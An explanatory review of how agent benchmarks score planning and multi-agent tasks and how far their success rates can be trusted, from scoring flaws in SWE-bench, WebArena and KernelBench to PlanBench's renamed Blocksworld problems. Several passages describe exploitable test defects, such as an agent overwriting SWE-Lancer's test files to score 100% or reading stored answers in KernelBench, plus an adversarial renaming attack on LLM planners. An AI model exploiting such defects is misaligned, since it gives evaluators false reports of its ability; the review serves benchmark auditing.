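# Benchmarks for planning and multi-agent tasks in language-model agents: what they cover and how far their scores can be trusted

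## What an agent benchmark measures and how its score can mislead

A benchmark for language-model agents consists of a fixed set of tasks, an environment for doing them and a rule for scoring the result. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and picks its next action until it stops or runs out of time. Earlier language-model benchmarks mostly posed questions with known answers, while agent benchmarks set tasks such as finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, arranging a trip, dealing with an airline customer or running a shop that competes with others. The main reported score is usually the success rate, the share of tasks that the scoring rule counts as completed.

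AI companies publish benchmark success rates with their new models. OpenAI also uses benchmark results in its decisions about deployment and safety, according to its July 2026 review, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. So it matters whether a success rate of 70% means what it appears to mean. It is easier to see how a score can mislead by looking at a single task than at a leaderboard.

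### One task from start to finish

In an invented example, an agent manages bookings for a public library's meeting rooms. Its instruction is to move Thursday's reading group to a room for at least twelve people, keep the starting time, and tell the organiser. The agent has four tools, which list the rooms, list the bookings, change a booking and send a message. The environment is a small database with the same contents at the start of every run. The reading group has Room 2 at six o'clock. Room 5 has fourteen seats, but a choir has it until half past six. Room 7 has twelve seats and is free.

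The agent lists the bookings and finds the group, then lists the rooms and sees that Rooms 5 and 7 are large enough. It tries Room 5, but the tool returns an error because of the choir. The agent moves the group to Room 7, writes to the organiser and stops. The end state is a database with one changed row and one sent message. A scoring program compares this with a stored correct end state and records a 1. If the benchmark has a hundred such tasks and the agent scores 1 on 63 of them, its success rate is 63%.

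Planning means choosing and ordering actions to reach a goal, both before the agent starts and while it works. In the library, the agent has to look before it books and book before it writes to the organiser, and it has to revise its plan because of the clash in Room 5. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, describe planning similarly, as breaking a problem into manageable subtasks and finding a path through them. Some benchmarks require a complete plan in advance, and others let the agent act. The same model can score differently on the two kinds, since an agent that acts can recover from a bad first idea.

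An agent's benchmark score measures the model together with its scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, memory and standing instructions. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of the scaffold's effect from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult professional work. With the model held fixed, switching from one competitive scaffold to another changed the share of tasks passed by between 4.9 and 7.2 percentage points. Switching models made roughly three times as much difference. If two models ran in different scaffolds, a five-point lead for one is therefore very weak evidence that it is the better model.

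Multi-agent work involves several agents, each with its own context (the text given to its model). The work is cooperative when the agents share a goal, as when one handles the library's rooms and another its correspondence. It is competitive when one agent's gain is another's loss, as when two agents act for different clubs that both want Room 7. Much real work is a mix of the two. The clubs compete for the better room, but both are worse off if they never agree on a timetable. All of these cases are harder to score than single-agent work, because a team's end state does not show what each agent contributed, and a competitor's result depends on its opponents.

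### Ways of scoring

A verifier is a program that checks a plan or an end state against stated conditions. For the library, it would check that the new room seats twelve, that nothing clashes and that the time is unchanged. Its great advantage is that it passes any solution that meets the conditions, including one the benchmark's designers never thought of. But it doesn't check conditions that nobody wrote down. In Agents' Last Exam, Zhang and colleagues found a data-processing task whose verifier compared five totals but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to. A solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer" got full marks.

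End-state matching compares the final database with a stored one. An agent that says "I have moved the booking" still fails if the row has not changed. The method can wrongly fail an agent when a task has several good end states and the designers stored only one. If a Room 8 with twenty seats had also been free, an agent that chose it would have failed despite completing the task.

Text matching looks for a stored string in the agent's answer. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it ignores what the answer means. A search for "Room 7" also passes the reply "not Room 7" and a reply that lists every room in the building. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this kind of flaw in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working replica websites, where answers padded with irrelevant material still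 passed.

The standard way to grade code is to run tests, which check what a program does, regardless of how it is written. Depending on the cases they contain, tests can pass incomplete solutions or fail correct ones. Zhang and colleagues took the correct solutions to 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and removed one block of changes at a time. On 36 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still got full marks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of another coding benchmark, documents a test that could fail a solution for following the instructions. The agent was told to fall back on a directory's name, which gave "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the reference solution strips the ending, a step the instructions never mention.

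Milestones give an agent points for intermediate steps: finding the booking, finding a free room, making the change and telling the organiser. They distinguish an agent that failed at the last step from one that made no progress, but they also reward incomplete work. An agent that moves the reading group but tells nobody earns three of the four points, even though twelve people will still go to Room 2.

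An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's work. It can assess things that string comparison cannot, such as whether the message to the organiser is clear, but it also makes errors. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, relies on a single judge for all its tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave that judge identical input twice, with the setting that controls randomness at zero. The verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks, and on 47 the judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer.

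Human graders can recognise a good solution that nobody foresaw and notice damage that no checklist mentions, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. When OpenAI reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which has since been repaired, five engineers examined each suspect task, and OpenAI had to send their disagreements to another round of review. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken. In a parallel review, AI agents under human supervision judged 200 to be broken.

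### Two conditions for a sound score

Zhu and colleagues reduce the ways a score can go wrong to two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity requires that the scoring rule reports success if and only if the agent really did the task. If *A* stands for having the ability, *S* for success at the task and *P* for a positive score, the conditions are

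*A* ⇔ *S* (task validity) and *S* ⇔ *P* (outcome validity).

*A* ⇔ *S* never holds strictly, because ability comes in degrees and a capable agent sometimes makes mistakes, so it is better to treat it as a standard that a task can approach. Each equivalence can fail in two directions, which gives four kinds of error.

Some tasks contain a shortcut that lets an agent succeed without the ability being tested. In KernelBench, the task is to write fast programs for graphics processors. An early version left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where a program could read them instead of computing anything. Other tasks are impossible, so even capable agents fail them. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, one task concerned the battery's charge, but the virtual machine had no battery. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that the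 folder that should have held the reading was empty.

Outcome validity fails when the scoring rule passes bad work, which makes scores too high, or rejects good work, which makes them too low. KernelBench's tests varied the input values but never their arrangement in memory or the dimensions of the data. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the rate of correct programs by about 31 points. In the other direction, a WebArena task asked which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. An agent correctly listed all five such posts, but the benchmark recorded a failure.

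Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 recorded failures from five computer-use benchmarks and found errors that make scores too low. In 16 of the failures (10.7%) the agent had done the task, and in 7 (4.7%) the task itself was broken. The rate of wrong verdicts ranged from none in 24 for WorkArena, which checks database records, to five in 23 for WebArena. Two language models labelled every run, and people independently relabelled 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. The rates for individual benchmarks are rough because each had so few runs, and the sample can't be used to estimate undeserved passes because it included only failures.

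Errors of this size do not fall evenly on all agents. Let *p* be an agent's true success rate, *α* the share of bad work that the scoring rule passes and *β* the share of good work that it fails. The measured rate is then

*p*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *p*)*α*.

If, for example, a benchmark wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts (*α*) and wrongly rejects 10% of successful ones (*β*), an agent that truly succeeds 20% of the time scores 22%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 81.5%. Wrong rejections lower a weak agent's score only slightly, but they limit even a perfect agent to 90%.

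Coding benchmarks have reached that point. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair jobs from real software projects. In the six months before OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* appeared in February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July after judging about 30% of its tasks broken. Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models already passed 80.3% of all the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests were too thin or because the models guessed what the instructions left out.

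Benchmarks can also overstate what agents can do. In Agents' Last Exam, Zhang and colleagues had one AI agent search the scoring programs for defects and another try to refute each finding. Of the 158 findings that survived, 91 made the scoring too lenient and 29 too strict. The origin of the tests probably explains much of the difference between this benchmark and SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI points out that SWE-Bench Pro's tests come from open-source projects, whose developers wrote them to confirm one particular change, so they tend to accept only that change.

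### The audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has ten checks on task validity, twenty on outcome validity and thirteen on reporting. Only the outcome checks that fit a benchmark's scoring method apply to it. They collected 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies had cited between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won academic awards, and audited ten with public code. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Eight of the ten were published without any acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

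The two counts of seven each include very different faults. MLE-bench, which sets machine-learning competitions, failed only one check on task validity, because its prompt does not state which versions of Python and other tools the agent has. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, counts the same, even though an agent could overwrite the test files inside a locked archive and score 100% without solving anything. The audit also separates the two conditions less clearly in practice than in its definitions. Its text presents the do-nothing agent that passes some tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, as a failure of task validity, while its detailed assessment marks τ-bench down only on outcome checks. The "Sample.app" task could go under either heading. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) offers a workable test for such cases, which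 is to imagine giving the prompt to five competent developers who have not seen the tests. If most would write something the tests reject, the task is at fault.

Audits also go out of date, since maintainers repair their benchmarks and new ones replace them. Zhang and colleagues' check of six benchmarks in November 2026 suggests that the problem persists beyond the cases audited earlier. They ran attempts of known quality through the official scoring programs: correct solutions, solutions with one step missing or one value altered, and runs in which the agent did nothing. They confirmed defects in all six benchmarks, including 57 of 146 tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and 27 of 82 in Agents' Last Exam, but only 6 of 66 in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and 3 of 70 in TB-Science, a similar one for scientific tasks. The two low figures are probably undercounts,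 because the altered solutions there were generic rather than aimed at weak points in the scoring, and close to half the tasks could not be tested.

### From the score to the ability

Even if every library task is sound and every verdict correct, the success rate measures only how many library tasks were completed, which is rarely what anyone wants to know. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. The share of bookings moved correctly is a criterion, which one can count, while "planning ability" is a construct, which one has to infer. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people take it to measure. The idea comes from psychology, which has long had to measure things such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct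 validity in large language model evaluations*, borrows it because users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a given mathematics benchmark.

Construct validity is easy to confuse with coverage and external validity. Coverage is the range of situations and abilities that a benchmark tests. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test, with real people and real consequences. If the library score is labelled "planning" but nearly every task mainly requires reading a table of rooms, construct validity is low. If the tasks do require planning but never involve a recurring booking or more than five steps, the score may measure short plans well, but its coverage is limited. External validity is low if an agent plans well over a wide range of test tasks but fails in an actual library, as it might when the organiser changes her mind halfway through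 and a mistake leaves people without a room.

Coding also provides evidence about external validity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of software projects whether they would accept solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The study covered four maintainers, three projects and 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The result does show that many solutions that passed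 the tests were not fit to use. Effects on the people an agent serves, or on the money it earns or saves, are even further removed from passing tests, and evaluations of agents measure them much less often than task completion.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how carefully benchmark makers attend to these problems. The study began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark is meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its authors drew.

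Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the papers used complete real-world tasks. For scoring, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching of answers, 17.1% on LLM judges and 13.0% on human ratings. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most papers a reader cannot tell whether a small lead is due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

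These figures describe language-model benchmarks in general, not only those for agents, and they exclude benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The coding is also somewhat unreliable. Two reviewers read a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues also use "construct validity" as a broad term for a single property that includes both coverage and realism.

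Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the papers measured a composite of several skills. Their example is "agentic capabilities", which includes recognising what a user intends and producing output in the right format. A low score on such a benchmark could come from weakness in any of the component skills. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components separately, and testing skills such as formatting on their own, so that a formatting error is not mistaken for a failure to reason.

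## PlanBench and planning problems written in a formal language

Planning problems written in a formal language avoid most of the scoring errors described above, because their designers state every rule and a program can check whether any proposed plan works. PlanBench, the best-known benchmark of this kind for language models, supplied much of the evidence for the claim that language models cannot plan. Later tests of the same kind have refuted that claim for the strongest models. Construct validity is still a concern, because many models solve fewer problems when only the names in them change, and it is unclear whether that reveals a weakness in planning.

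### A problem with three blocks

Researchers usually write formal planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A domain file defines the kinds of fact that can hold and the actions that can change them. A problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end.

In Blocksworld, a much-used domain, a hand moves blocks around a table one at a time, and it can only move a block that has nothing on top. Suppose that block C is on block A, that A and B are on the table, and that the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The problem file would contain these lines:

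```
(:init (on C A) (on-table A) (on-table B)
       (clear C) (clear B) (hand-empty))
(:goal (and (on A B) (on B C)))
```

A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. Any fact missing from the first list is false. The domain file defines four actions:

| Action | Required facts | Facts that become true | Facts that become false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up *x* | *x* on table, *x* clear, hand empty | holding *x* | *x* on table, *x* clear, hand empty |
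| put down *x* | holding *x* | *x* on table, *x* clear, hand empty | holding *x* |
| unstack *x* from *y* | *x* on *y*, *x* clear, hand empty | holding *x*, *y* clear | *x* on *y*, *x* clear, hand empty |
| stack *x* on *y* | holding *x*, *y* clear | *x* on *y*, *x* clear, hand empty | holding *x*, *y* clear |

Let *pre*, *add* and *del* stand for the three sets of facts that belong to an action. The action can run in a state *s* only if *pre* ⊆ *s*, and it produces the new state (*s* − *del*) ∪ *add*. A plan is valid if every action can run when its turn comes and the final state contains the whole goal. A verifier therefore only has to work through the plan in order:

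| Step | Action | Facts the verifier looks for | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | hand holds C; A and B clear on the table |
| 2 | put down C | holding C | all three blocks clear on the table |
| 3 | pick up B | B on table, B clear, hand empty | hand holds B; A and C clear on the table |
| 4 | stack B on C | holding B, C clear | B on C; A clear on the table |
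| 5 | pick up A | A on table, A clear, hand empty | hand holds A; B on C |
| 6 | stack A on B | holding A, B clear | A on B, B on C |

Both goal facts hold after step 6, so the plan passes. Without step 2, the verifier would stop at "pick up B", because the hand would still be holding C. A plan that ended after step 4 would run without error but fail the final check, since A would still be on the table.

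The example is small but requires some foresight. A planner that pursued the goal "A on B" first would cover B, then have to take A off again to move B onto C. Planning researchers call this arrangement the Sussman anomaly.

In one PlanBench example, GPT-4 used six actions to reach a goal that needs four, because it moved a block that was not in the way. The plan passed PlanBench's verifier, VAL, but would have failed a comparison with the stored four-step solution.

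Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 arrangements, five blocks in 501 and ten in almost 59 million. Classical planners, which are programs built to find plans, avoid looking at most of these arrangements by estimating the remaining distance to the goal.

### PlanBench's tasks and the Mystery version

Most claims that language models could plan rested on everyday tasks such as household chores. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) objected that such tasks cannot distinguish planning from recalling familiar routines. Their benchmark states all the rules in the prompt and uses two domains from the International Planning Competition, a contest for classical planners. It has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks each, and 285 Logistics problems, in which trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them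 between cities. A program translates each problem from PDDL, a formal planning language, into English for the model, then translates the model's answer back into PDDL so that a verifier can check it.

PlanBench has eight types of task, only two of which require writing a plan from scratch. The percentages are the shares of Blocksworld problems that two early OpenAI models got right when given worked examples.

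| Task type | What the model has to do | GPT-4 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | find any valid plan | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| Cost-optimal planning | find a cheapest plan | 33.0% | 5.8% |
| Plan verification | judge a plan and explain any fault | 58.6% | 12.0% |
| Plan execution | give the state after a series of actions | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| Goal reformulation | solve the example again with its goal restated | 58.0–87.0% | 60.5–77.8% |
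| Plan reuse | solve a problem with the first part of the example's plan | 65.3% | 17.0% |
| Replanning | revise a plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| Plan generalisation | extend a repeating pattern to a new problem | 28.2% | 9.8% |

The goal reformulation row shows why an average over the eight tasks would mean little. Copying the example's plan is enough to pass two of the task's three variants. InstructGPT scored 77.8% on both, probably by copying, since it could solve hardly any new problems.

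The Mystery version replaces the names in a domain but keeps its rules. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "stack" becomes "overcome". Facts are renamed too, so a clear block has "province", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block on top of another "craves" it. The three-block plan above would begin "feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C". Another version uses random strings of letters and digits as names. A classical planner treats all these versions as the same problem, since it only checks whether symbols match each other.

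### The case that language models cannot plan

GPT-4's success rate at generating Blocksworld plans fell from 34.3% to 4.3% with the misleading names and to 2.0% with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes were "more likely due to pattern matching rather than reasoning", since changing the names should not have affected reasoning. They also rechecked GPT-4's failed plans under more forgiving rules, first ignoring which facts each action makes false, then ignoring preconditions, then ignoring both. Many plans still did not reach the goal, so forgotten preconditions did not explain all the failures.

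Two years later, the pattern still held for ordinary language models. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that the best of them, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the Blocksworld problems, but none reached 5% on the Mystery version. LRMs, or large reasoning models, generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of the problems with random strings.

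That was a large advance, but it did not carry over to bigger problems. On 110 Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans took 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. It also produced full plans for more than half of the problems that the researchers had made unsolvable.

Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, also found that performance varied by domain. They gave nine models 93 problems from past planning competitions. The two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, each solved 63.4%. Models did well on problems about stacking blocks and running lifts, but all of them did poorly on problems where a robot bartender has to keep its glasses clean or a household robot has to work around obstacles. Some of the problems had been public since 2000, so Goebel and Zips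 could not rule out that models reproduced solutions from their training data.

### The comparison with classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) addressed both problem size and the risk of memorised solutions by generating 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Besides Blocksworld, the domains involve making sandwiches for children with allergies, painting floor tiles, running a lift, directing planetary rovers, pushing boxes in the puzzle Sokoban, collecting spanners to tighten nuts, and delivering packages. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some plans have more than a thousand steps.

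Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write a search program or call a planner. The three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. LAMA is the usual baseline in this research, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won two tracks of the 2023 competition. The validator VAL checked the models' plans, and any valid plan counted, however long. In a second round, random strings replaced every name.

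| System | Solved with meaningful names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

By PlanBench's definition, a model that solves 231 such tasks without familiar names can plan. The general claim that language models cannot plan is therefore false, though it fairly summarized GPT-4's results.

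It is less clear whether the best model has overtaken the classical planners, because the results are noisy enough that 245 against 234 is close to a tie. Each model tried each task only once, and removing the names unexpectedly improved some results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more delivery tasks without them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more spanner tasks.

The total also depends heavily on the choice of domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu by 44 tasks to 23 in the sandwich domain and by 45 to 30 in the spanner domain. Corrêa and colleagues note that the actions in both domains follow a repetitive pattern. Across the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner, solved 181 tasks to Gemini's 156. It solved 31 rover tasks to Gemini's 16, and all 45 lift tasks to Gemini's 36. Choosing the best of the three classical planners for each domain would solve 253 tasks.

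A large problem is also easier than it looks if any valid plan is accepted. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often solved Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. This method needs at most four actions per block and no search. With 477 blocks, the difficulty is keeping track of the blocks accurately through as many as 1,908 actions. That is a real achievement that earlier models could not manage, but it is a different skill from searching through millions of possible arrangements.

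Results from newer models on PlanBench itself are harder to interpret. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, updated in 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of a sample of Mystery Blocksworld problems, while GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%. GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% across four PlanBench problem sets, while GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model from the same company, averaged 76.6%. The gap between those two models is more likely due to a difference in settings, such as how long each model reasons before it answers, than to a decline in ability.

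The study also replaced the verifier, PlanBench's main advantage, with GPT-5-mini, which judged whether each plan matched a reference plan in plain English. When GPT-5-mini graded the same GPT-5.4 plans three times, the success rate on each PlanBench set varied by 6 to 10 points. This variation is too small to explain the gap between the two models, but it makes differences of a few points meaningless.

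### What renaming tests

A lower score after renaming doesn't by itself show that a language model can't plan, because the original names can help even a model that can. "Holding C" makes it clear that the hand is full, while "pain C" doesn't, so the original version is easier to read. The original names may also help the model recall worked examples from its training data.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the names of facts and actions with meaningless tokens. The success rates were 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0%, respectively. The problems and their shortest plans were identical, so only the names can explain the decline. The model never refused to answer, and the additional failures came from malformed actions and actions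 whose preconditions did not hold.

Because the test used only 40 problems, the overall fall is much better established than the shape of the curve. The 95% confidence intervals for the first and last figures are 52.0–79.9% and 26.3–55.4%. Qwen 2.5-72B is also far weaker than the models that Corrêa and colleagues found to rival classical planners. In that study, the loss from renaming shrank as models improved, from 40.8% of solved tasks for DeepSeek-R1 to 25.9% for GPT-5 and 5.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Debnath and colleagues have therefore shown that names can matter a great deal, but the fall they measured is weak evidence of how much names affect the best current models.

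Names chosen to make plans fail reduce success more than random names do. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained one language model to invent such names for another model's planning problems. They rewarded the attacking model each time a plan missed its goal, and gave it a smaller reward for names far in meaning from the originals. The resulting names cut success by over 70%, even on fairly easy problems. This is better evidence of how badly misleading words can interfere with reasoning than of "pure" planning ability, which Obadinma and Zhu say it tests because the model has no familiar cues to exploit. A person who can plan would also make mistakes if "lift" meant "drop".

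Even rare errors in reading formal rules can spoil a long plan. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the formal rules of 35 games and asked, for example, for the state that follows a given move. This requires a model to apply rules but not to choose a plan. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a completely correct next state in over 95% of cases, but accuracy fell as the number of moves to follow grew. If a model applies the rules correctly 99% of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, it gets through a 16-step plan without a mistake 85% of the time. At 97% per step, it does so 61% of the time.

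Trouble reading the problems cannot fully explain the low scores, though. When Valmeekam and colleagues told GPT-4 which ordinary word each Mystery word stood for, its success rate rose only to about 10%, compared with 34% with ordinary names. More recently, La Malfa and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write out problems in PDDL, with several rounds of correction, and pass them to a classical planner. It solved every Mystery Blocksworld problem in the sample this way. GPT-5.4 could evidently record the disguised rules correctly, so its low score without the planner must have come largely from difficulty searching for a plan.

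Memory is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a model can recognise a problem by its structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on the renamed tasks shows that it regularly identified four of the eight domains (Blocksworld, the floor tiles, Sokoban and the deliveries). A grid of objects that can be pushed but not pulled is still recognisable as Sokoban even if every word is a random string. In those four domains, the model could still use whatever it had learned about them in training, despite the new names.

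However, Corrêa and colleagues' figures show that Gemini's score fell by almost the same amount in the domains it recognised as in the other four. It went from 104 solved tasks to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition had kept its score high, the score in the other four should have fallen more. Gemini may have recognised more domains than it named, but there is no sign that its performance depended on doing so.

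A renaming test is thus more informative when a model passes than when it fails. A model that keeps its score doesn't need familiar words to plan. If the score drops, we can't tell from the test alone whether the model failed to plan or had trouble with the strange vocabulary. GPT-4's sharp drop in score on Mystery Blocksworld was good evidence that its planning was fragile, but weaker evidence that it was not planning at all. To rule out memorization as well, a benchmark would need domains with new rules in addition to new names.

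### Two planning abilities in ACPBench-Hard

The success rate for complete plans also doesn't show which part of planning goes wrong. *ACPBench* (2024) breaks planning into seven kinds of question, all generated from PDDL and asked in yes-or-no or multiple-choice form. Its successor, ACPBench-Hard, has eight kinds and requires the model to write its own answers.

Some of these questions are about the next move. In the three-block problem, a model might have to list the actions possible at the start (unstack C from A, and pick up B) or give the state after one of them. Others are about which facts or actions can be reached by some series of moves, or which facts are landmarks, meaning that every valid plan must make them true at some point. "A is clear" is a landmark in the example because the hand cannot lift A until C is removed.

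Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, examined whether one underlying ability could account for the answers to all 1,040 questions. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of those who take a test and the difficulty of its questions together. In the version that fitted best, a model has two abilities, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, a question has a difficulty on each, *b*₁ and *b*₂, and the probability of a correct answer is

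*σ*(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × *σ*(*θ*₂ − *b*₂), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Because the two terms are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the terms are 0.9 and 0.2, the model has an 18% chance of answering correctly.

Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which means judging which actions can run and what they change. It improved in larger models and in models that reasoned step by step. The second, structural enumeration, means working out what is reachable and what every plan must pass through, and it hardly improved. On the hardest kind of question, about which actions can ever become possible, the average score was 2.9%. The average was about 63% when the same questions required only a yes or no, but guessing would give 50%.

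An experiment supports the distinction. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of reachable states, its score on one kind of reachability question rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model instead had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35.4%, mostly because it encoded the rules wrongly. Padding of the same length as the list did not change the score, while a list with errors lowered it sharply.

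The evidence is weaker for a general claim about language models. The eleven models tested were all open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, so none was comparable to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding a second ability to the statistical model improved its accuracy in predicting held-out answers only modestly, from 84.7% to 86.1%. The questions also do not divide perfectly between the two abilities, since listing the actions that can run is difficult on both scales.

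Even so, the distinction helps to explain the mixed results on complete plans. Solving Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table requires accurate operational reasoning but almost no enumeration. A model could therefore do very well in Blocksworld and still do poorly on problems where it has to compare many possible routes. Its Blocksworld score would then measure something narrower than "planning ability".

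### What these problems leave out

Most of these tests accept any valid plan, though one PlanBench task requires an optimal one. Corrêa and colleagues did not test for shortest plans, and they write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding them. This matters in practice because a delivery firm, for example, would not be satisfied with a valid route that took three times as long as necessary.

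Basic PDDL also cannot represent time or quantities, and each action always has the same effect, so a problem cannot include a deadline, a tank of fuel or a lorry that might break down. The agent also knows every relevant fact from the start. These are limits of the benchmarks more than of the language. *TESS* (2026), a paper on planning for robots, points out that extensions of PDDL for time, numbers, chance and incomplete observation have existed for about two decades.

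*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers some of what these tests leave out. In its 4,209 cases, an agent plans with software tools, some of which are irrelevant or broken, and some of the requests cannot be fulfilled. Adding irrelevant tools lowered the share of GPT-5's complete plans that were correct from 77.3% to 55.4%. When a request lacked necessary information, GPT-5 declined to make a plan in only 40% of cases, and the best of the twelve models did so in 65%. All twelve did better when they could see the results of earlier steps and only had to choose the next ones. This is closer to how agents work than writing the whole plan in advance, as PlanBench and Corrêa and colleagues require. However, the scores are less reliable, because an LLM judge grades the plans and no verifier could check most of them. Benchmarks that use everyday requests, such as arranging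 a trip, involve the same trade-off between coverage and reliability.

The success rate also doesn't measure how much money, time or computation a planner uses. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues paid $42.12 per hundred problems for o1-preview, which took an average of 40 seconds on a Blocksworld problem. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems on a personal computer, at about a quarter of a second each. The prices are out of date, but language models still use far more computing resources than classical planners. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, the classical planners ran on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1, which needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, solved fewer tasks than any of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, so part of the effect of unfamiliar names was extra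 computation, which its score of 231 does not reflect.

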